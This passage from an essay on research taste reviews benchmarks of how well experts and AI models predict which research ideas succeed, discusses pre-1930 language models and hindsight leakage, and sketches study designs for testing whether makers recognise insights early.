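The final test used 92 pairs in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers agree with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model in August, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. With 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten points, so even Fable 5 was only just above chance. It needed a lot of reasoning to reach 60%, and agreed only 48% of the time at its low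 reasoning setting.

The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, which an experiment could settle. In 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and no experiment can settle how much novelty should count. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, which a second reading could correct.

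Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the 77% is not a measure of the experts' accuracy. The experts in Wen's study usually agreed with their panel, but the panels were right only about half the time. A model that scores 60% in *TASTE* might predict results better or worse than the researchers do. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but has the same limitation. It uses proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness, so a model does well if its judgments match the reviewers'.

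### Learning from earlier experiments

Experts usually choose between ideas in a setting they know, where they can consult their own earlier results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much such results help. They collected records of 2,653 experiments in nine settings, including training small language models from scratch and making a finished model run faster. The experiments used about 172,000 hours on H100s, graphics chips that companies use to train AI. Each record describes one change to a standard recipe and how much it helped or hurt.

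A language model, usually Claude Opus 5, then predicted the effects of changes it had not seen. Wang and colleagues compared the predicted ranking of these effects with the true ranking using a rank correlation *ρ*, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Across five settings, *ρ* averaged 0.51 when the model had no records to read and rose to 0.77 when it could read records from the same setting.

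As with reviewers' scores, the correlation can be turned into the chance of picking the better of two changes, which for ranks is roughly

½ + arcsin(2 sin(π*ρ*/6))/π

so the records raised it from about 68% to 79%. Even the lower figure beats the experts in Wen's study, but the task was easier in some ways. The model knew the exact recipe it was changing, and a random pair of changes often includes one that does real harm, whereas both ideas in a published comparison usually work to some degree.

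Records made more difference than a better model or more thinking. In one setting, Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models, and the worst model with records did better than the best model without them. Raising Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest level of reasoning increased *ρ* only from 0.61 to 0.65. With records, *ρ* reached 0.89 at the lowest level.

Records from other settings also helped, but less. Wang and colleagues used five settings in which small language models learn from ordinary text, and for each one they gave Opus 5 only the records from the other four. The rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, which is roughly equivalent to ranking 77% of pairs correctly instead of 72%. This comes closer than the other tests to testing whether an improvement is a hack, because Opus 5 has to judge whether a change that worked in one setting will work in another. However, the settings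 were very similar, and the language models had only 100 to 190 million parameters, too small to show gains that appear or vanish at larger scale.

A list of past successes can mislead people who don't ask why the changes succeeded. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted the effect of a variant of Muon on a recipe called Nanochat by averaging the effects of the most similar changes in the records. Those changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so the method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Without any records, Opus 5 had predicted that the variant would make the recipe worse by 0.035, presumably because it could see what the recipe already contained.

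Better predictions also led to better choices. The model picked three changes to try from each group of 16 candidates. The gap between its best pick and the best available change shrank by an average of 58% when the model had records from the same setting, and by 52% when it had records from the other settings.

### Taste as computing saved

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) lets forecasters test their ideas as they go. It has eight research problems, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model, each with a clear numerical score. A person or a model acts as the researcher, who chooses an experiment, sees the score, and interprets the results before planning the next experiment. A separate AI program writes all the code, so programming skill doesn't count. The limit is 40 hours on one H100 chip.

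They define taste as computing saved. If *C*(*s*) is the computing time someone needs to reach a score *s*, a model's taste is

*C*ₑₓₚₑᵣₜ(*s*) / *C*ₘₒ𝒹ₑₗ(*s*)

where *s* is the final score of whichever of the two did worse. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a taste of 2. If a model ends its 40 hours at a score the expert reached in four, its taste is 0.1.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts tried each problem, without AI help in planning experiments, and only the best attempt counted. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 0.07 against them. The best model in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The range is wide mainly because there are only eight problems, but the result still suggests that Opus 5.5 was more efficient than the best expert. Its runs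 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

A high score on this measure doesn't require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to classify 540 of the final solutions by originality. Most of the weaker ones tuned a known recipe, and most of the better ones combined several known methods. A few changed a component. None of the 540, and none of the experts' solutions, contained a component that was new to the research literature. Someone who remembers many published methods and combines them sensibly can therefore show excellent taste on this measure. That skill is valuable, but people may have little chance to show a deeper one in 40 hours on one chip.

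The models were also worse than the experts at judging what a result meant. The strongest human researchers first repeated a run to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, a slightly older model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated anything. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely gave up on an idea partway, whereas the experts typically tested one change at a time. Recognising an insight depends partly on judging results well, because the maker has to notice which of many results deserves attention.

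Having a score to aim at matters too, and most important research questions come without a scoring program. For four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the researcher had to work out how to measure progress. On these, Claude Opus 5.0's taste fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems the drop could be chance, but it is what one would expect.

### Why the results seem to conflict

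A reader could conclude from these studies that experts predict no better than chance, that they predict much better than AI, or that AI now predicts better than they do.

| Study | What counts as right | What the forecaster knows | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs | Benchmark result | Descriptions; the model also looks up papers | 49% | 64% |
| Wen and colleagues, 1,585 pairs | Benchmark result | Descriptions and older papers | Not tested | 77% |
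| Mule and colleagues | Benchmark result | Descriptions | Not tested | 77% |
| Baig and colleagues | Researchers' preference | Proposals | 77% | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues | Measured effect | Recipe and past experiments | Not tested | About 79% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Computing saved | Result of every experiment so far | 1 | 2.3 |

The tests measure different things. In Wen's study, forecasters had one guess about a result, and the experts' guesses were close to useless. Baig and colleagues measured whether a model agrees with a small group of safety researchers, but a model may disagree with them without being wrong about the research. In *TasteVal*, a bad guess wastes one experiment.

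Feedback can make up for poor foresight. Suppose a project involves ten choices, and a researcher has a 60% chance of being right about each. If the researcher has to make all ten in advance, the chance of getting every one right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and on average four will be wrong. If the researcher can test each choice before making the next, they will typically find that four don't work and drop them. The project ends up in good shape even though the forecasts were barely better than chance.

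The models in *TasteVal* seem to work somewhat like this. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments from the same run. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, of which about 0.21 was unavoidable noise. The best models closed about half of the gap between those two figures. Their predictions were still far from accurate, even though the best models used computing more efficiently than the experts did.

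This fits Kahneman and Klein's claim that intuition needs quick and clear feedback. It also makes the experts' 49% less surprising. They had nine minutes per pair, no results of their own, and no chance to learn from their mistakes during the test. Professionals may well choose better in their own laboratories, but the available experiments haven't measured that.

### Which ideas will last?

All these tests measure success soon after an idea appears, using a benchmark or the judgment of a reviewer or colleague. In *TastyBench*, Parv Mahajan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure something closer to lasting importance. They distinguish strategic taste, which is choosing the right problem, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. They gave models summaries of papers and asked which of two would gather citations faster. The models were quite bad at this, but Mahajan and colleagues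 suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of taste. Jaffe and Sherburn mention later tests that rank completed papers or check whether a model's ideas resemble papers that became influential. These tests rely on finished research, and a model's training data may include what people later said about it.

Nobody seems to have asked people to predict, before trying an idea, how much other work would depend on it in ten years, and then waited to find out. Tests that ask forecasters which of two ideas will score higher can't answer that question, because a deep idea can at first score worse than a shallower one. Bahdanau's first translator with attention scored well below an established phrase-based system. A forecaster asked which would score higher would have been right to choose the phrase-based system, even though attention turned out to be the deeper idea.

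## What evidence would settle the question?

Researchers would have to ask many makers whether they think their improvements are hacks or insights, seal the answers, and compare them years later with how the improvements turned out. The researchers would have to make their hardest choices before collecting any data.

Researchers would have to define depth and significance first, because people who define them afterwards can pick definitions that suit the famous cases. In machine learning, they could measure how general a change is by naming 20 settings in advance and counting how many it improves without further tuning. They could test the maker's explanation with an experiment designed to refute it, as a group at MIT did for batch normalization. To measure significance, they could count the independent teams that still use the change after ten years.

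A study would ask makers to rate each idea's depth and significance separately, before trying it, after the first result, and again a year later. Probabilities are better than marks out of ten, because anyone can later check how often predictions like "5% chance that 50 teams will use this" came true. The study would have to follow every idea, including those that makers dropped after an afternoon. The people who score the outcomes must not see the early ratings, since knowing that a maker was excited may lead them to find depth where there is little.

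It would help to compare makers' judgments with an outsider's ratings of the same ideas, based on the same documents, and with a simple formula that predicts each idea's future from the size of its first gain. If the makers do no better, they probably knew nothing that wasn't in the documents.

Scorers make mistakes too, which hides some of the makers' skill. If the scores from two independent panels correlate at only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.7 between early judgement and depth will appear as about 0.5 (0.7 × √0.5). If the panels don't agree at all, nobody can say what the makers should have recognised.

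### How many of the largest successes would a good judge catch?

Let *j* be the early judgement of an idea and *v* the logarithm of its eventual value, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The logarithm is convenient because a few ideas are worth thousands of times more than the rest. If both quantities follow bell curves and their correlation is *r*, then

*v* = *r j* + √(1 − *r*²) *e*

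where *e* stands for everything the judge couldn't see. An idea is in the top 1% if it is more than 2.33 standard deviations above average. The chance that an idea judged to be in the top 1% also ends there is

*P* = 100 ∫ φ(*j*) Φ((*r j* − 2.33)/√(1 − *r*²)) d*j*

with the integral running from 2.33 upwards. Here φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the share of it that lies below *x*.

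| Correlation | Right about which of two ideas does better | Ideas judged top 1% that end in the top 1% | Top 1% of successes that the judge misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 5.6% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 13% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 27% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 54% | 46% |

Even a judge whose ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with later success, far higher than studies of reviewers have found, would miss almost half of the largest successes.

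If early judgements of ideas have a correlation of 0.5 with the ideas' eventual value, ideas rated in the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in judgement, but only half that, 1.33, in value. To reach the top 1% in value, a typical one must turn out a full standard deviation better than expected, and most don't. Most of the largest successes come from the thousands of ideas with good but unremarkable ratings, because there are so many of them, even though each has only a small chance. On average, an idea that ends in the top 1% had an early rating 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, better than about 91% of all ideas, so its maker probably thought it was good but not the best in a hundred.

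Moderate skill at judging ideas is still useful. If judgments correlate with outcomes at 0.5, an idea judged to be in the top 1% is 13 times as likely to end up there as one picked at random, and a group that kept the best-rated tenth of its ideas would keep about half of the largest successes. But a group that could back only one idea in a hundred would usually choose one that didn't end up in the top 1%.

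A study needs only about 140 rated ideas to have an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.3. However, a correlation mostly describes ordinary ideas, and judgement may fail at the very top, as it may have done at the three medical journals that rejected all 14 of the most cited papers. Testing that requires looking at the top ideas directly. With 1,000 ideas, the judge would put ten in the top 1%, and even at a correlation of 0.5, there is about a one in four chance that none of the ten would turn out to belong there. With 10,000 ideas, the number of the judge's top 100 that turned out to belong there would be about 6 at a correlation of 0.3, 13 at 0.5 and 27 at 0.7. Reliably telling 0.3 from 0.5 this way would take roughly 10,000 ideas at minimum. If a researcher makes five improvements a year, 400 researchers would need five years to produce them.

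### A register of ratings

The most direct study design is a register in which research teams rate every change as they make it. In machine learning, the software that starts an experiment could require two numerical ratings before it runs. The ICML experiment is a partial precedent, but it included only finished papers and followed them for sixteen months.

The register's main weakness is that ratings can affect outcomes. Suppose the ratings are worthless, but managers assign people and computing strictly according to them. If differences in support account for a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of eventual value, the ratings will have a correlation of 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with it. Someone looking only at the register would credit the makers with considerable foresight. Funders face the same problem when they back the proposals a committee likes and then judge the committee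 by how those proposals turned out, because the ideas it rejected usually go untested.

Sealing the ratings would keep managers and funders from acting on them and makers from using them to impress a boss. But makers would still know their own opinions and work harder on the ideas they like. The organisers could avoid this by choosing some ideas by lottery and giving each the same budget and a new team, whatever its rating. Si and colleagues did something similar with 43 ideas. A lottery for 1,000 ideas would measure the correlation to within about 0.05, but would include only about ten ideas rated in the top 1%. Testing the top 1% properly would mean paying for many thousands of projects, most of which their makers would have abandoned.

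The register would also take at least ten years to provide much evidence about significance. By then, some teams would have broken up, and others would have stopped filling it in.

### Old notebooks and patents, read blind

Historians can study old inventions whose outcomes over several decades are already known. They could draw patents at random from an official register, or notebooks from a company that made all its engineers keep them. One group of readers would judge from each document how deep and how useful the maker thought the invention was. A second group, without seeing those judgements, would score what became of the invention. If two people in the first group each spent half an hour on every document, judging 10,000 documents would take 10,000 hours, or five to six years of full-time work for one person.

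Outcome measures already exist for many patents. *SciTBERT* (Gebhart and Funk, 2026) assembles tasks that include whether about 870,000 American patents were still in force after eight years, and how many later patents cited each of about a million patents within five years. Both outcomes measure significance, so readers would still need to judge depth.

Readers will recognise the telephone and the transistor, so they won't be judging those documents blind. The organisers could remove every document that a reader recognises, but they would mostly lose the largest successes, which the study needs most. Patent lawyers also exaggerate, and archives mostly keep the notebooks of inventors who succeeded.

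Modern readers may also misjudge which phrases were unusual at the time. SteamBERTh, a language model tuned to eighteenth-century English, was better suited to measuring innovation in patents of that period than models trained on modern text, according to *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025). Measuring how unusual a patent is could provide one of the simple formulas that makers' judgments should have to beat, though it doesn't show what the maker thought of the patent.

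### Language models that stop in 1930

A language model trained only on text from before an invention became important could read the documents without hindsight. Several groups have built such models since 2025. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. It was the largest such model its makers knew of in April 2026. Ranke-4B is a family of smaller models with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens (*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives an overview). Having several cut-offs is useful because researchers can test the same invention on a model with a 1913 cut-off and on one with a 1946 cut-off.

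Levine and colleagues measured how poorly talkie predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that the cut-off mostly worked, but they also found leaks. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws. The larger version also has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaks can occur because libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a document, and old books may carry newer introductions or footnotes. The more accurate modern programs for turning scanned pages into text can also insert modern facts by mistake.

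Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several of these models, including their own TypewriterLM, by asking about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. The table counts an answer if it gave correct information that was not in the question, even if it gave the wrong year.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Earlier events it could describe | Later events it could describe |
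|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The leaks look tiny, but these models also fail to retain most of what they were supposed to learn. If TypewriterLM can describe only a fifth of the events before its cut-off, its training data may include about five times as many later events as it can describe, or about 3% of all later events. The same correction gives 1.7% for talkie. These figures are rough because some answers may be lucky guesses and a leaked event may appear in only one document.

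Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to library catalogues, which often list a journal under the year it began. A volume from the 1960s can therefore be mistaken for a text from before 1913, which is how information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into TypewriterLM's training data. Such leaks are especially harmful to a study of recognition. Later texts mention successful inventions such as the transistor more often than less successful ones such as bubble memory, so even a small leak could make a model appear to have good judgement.

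The text can also leak later knowledge in subtler ways. Gebhart and Funk point out that a language model first divides text into pieces, and that common words get fewer pieces. If the list of pieces comes from text of all periods, "laser" may get a piece of its own, which hints that the word will matter. They trained a separate model, with its own list, for every year from 2013 to 2025. But they then fitted their formulas for predicting citations to patents from all years, so those predictions still use hindsight. A real forecast for a patent from 2014 must be fitted only to outcomes that people could have known in 2014.

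### Is a 1930 model a good judge of inventions?

Most attention to models trained only on old text has focused on whether they can make discoveries. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and described the photoelectric effect to it, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea, but it failed most of the time and did not seem to understand the physics.

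Judging an idea is a different task from having it. A fair test would mix Einstein's paper on light with a hundred forgotten physics papers from the same years and ask the model which were deep. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

The informal examples are not encouraging. Talkie's answer to a question about films with sound called them "overrated" and said that they would never replace silent ones (Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*), although Hollywood had almost stopped making silent films by 1930. Perhaps the model's training data included far more text from the decades before the change than from the two or three years after it, in which case its answers reflect opinions older than its cut-off. Most of TypewriterLM's text comes from the nineteenth century, so it probably has the same problem. Talkie's answers also vary. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that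 knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports an answer doubting that there would be a second world war, but Futurism describes a user who received a prediction of one for 1936. Researchers would need to ask each question many times and average the answers.

These models are also trained on the wrong writers for this purpose. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* notes that surviving historical texts come mostly from elites, so a model trained on them resembles a well-read outsider more than an engineer who has spent a year with a machine. Instruction training may also add modern taste, since Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to grade talkie's answers.

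Telling a strong modern model to pretend that it is 1930 would be simpler, but the model might still use later knowledge. In *Chronologic* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 out of 100 on questions about what people knew in the past, but it has also read what happened afterwards, often in the same documents as the event itself. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models that predicted share prices may have used later knowledge despite instructions meant to prevent it.

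Studies in finance give a rough measure of how much that knowledge helps. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared models that predict share returns with versions also trained on later text. For one model, the later text raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65. This ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much returns vary. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) found only a modest benefit in a similar test. Both studies predict returns over short periods. Hindsight could help much more with an invention whose importance later textbooks explain at length.

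The best compromise may be a model whose training text stops around 1999. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes one, and most text from the years just before then is easier to date and read than scanned Victorian books. The model could rate papers and patents from 2000, since we now know what became of them over more than twenty years. But it is much weaker than current models, so a failure could mean either that the ideas gave no sign of their depth or that the model couldn't understand them. If it succeeded and researchers could rule out leaks of later text into its training data, that would be strong evidence that an informed reader could have seen the signs at the time.

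Researchers can also ask current models to rate ideas that are too new for them to have read about, then wait to see how those ideas turn out. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) tested whether its judge model relied on memory by collecting 3,150 mathematics papers posted after the model's release, and found no sign that memory had improved its performance on older papers. Such checks are not conclusive, because researchers can't determine everything a model has read from its stated cut-off (*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026)). They can also miss the most important kind of hindsight, which is knowledge of the reputation a paper later gained. *PreScience* (2026) found little difference between forecasts for the month before a model's cut-off and the month after it, but a month-old paper has had little time to gain a reputation that a model could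 learn.

### Logs of AI research agents

People forget to write down the ideas they drop. An AI agent that does research on a computer can leave a record of every change it considered, every test it ran and what it wrote about the result. The software could require the agent to rate each idea before and after testing it, and thousands of runs would supply 10,000 rated ideas within weeks.

The greater advantage is that researchers can return to ideas the agent dropped. If a log contains the code, anyone can run a rejected change in other settings and find out whether it was deep, which nobody can do for an experiment that Watt abandoned. This also deals with self-fulfilling forecasts, since every change gets the same trial whatever the agent thought of it. But the trials would be expensive. The 2,653 experiments that Wang and colleagues collected took about 65 hours each on an H100 chip. At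 that rate, testing 10,000 changes in one new setting would take 650,000 hours, or $1.3 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, and 20 settings would cost $26 million. Testing a random sample of the dropped ideas would cost much less.

The logs provide little evidence of significance, because nobody else builds on most of an agent's work. They may also contain very few insights. None of the solutions in *TasteVal* had a new component, so a study could collect 10,000 ideas without finding a deep one. And when an agent proposes a known method, it may rate the method highly because it has read that the method works. The reasons it writes down may not be the ones that led to its choice.

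Even a clear result would apply only to agents, which can run more experiments than a person and have read far more papers, but don't spend years on one problem. Human researchers would have to rate some of the same changes before anyone could extend the result to people.

### Results that would decide it

Suppose makers' ratings after the first result correlated at 0.7 or more with the depth that blind scorers found years later. If this held for ideas chosen for support by lottery, and makers clearly beat both the outsiders and the simple formula, it would be strong evidence that people can recognise an insight while making it. If outsiders did just as well from the documents, people could still recognise an insight at the time, but its maker would have no private advantage in judging it.

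If people can recognize depth only in hindsight, makers' ratings after the first result would correlate with later depth scores at perhaps 0.2 or less, while the independent panels giving those later scores would agree closely with one another. If the correlation for the makers' own ratings then rose to 0.8 after other people had tried the ideas, the study would also show how long recognition takes. If the correlations were low and the panels disagreed, the results would support neither side.

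To test whether the answer differs between two fields, the organisers would need at least 160 ideas from each for a good chance of telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7. They should also say beforehand in which fields they expect makers to do better, because among twenty fields a few will stand out by chance. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition imply that makers should do better in fields with quick, clear feedback. If makers in slow fields did equally well, feedback would not be the explanation. Makers in every field might also judge depth well and significance badly, which a single rating of "importance" would not reveal.
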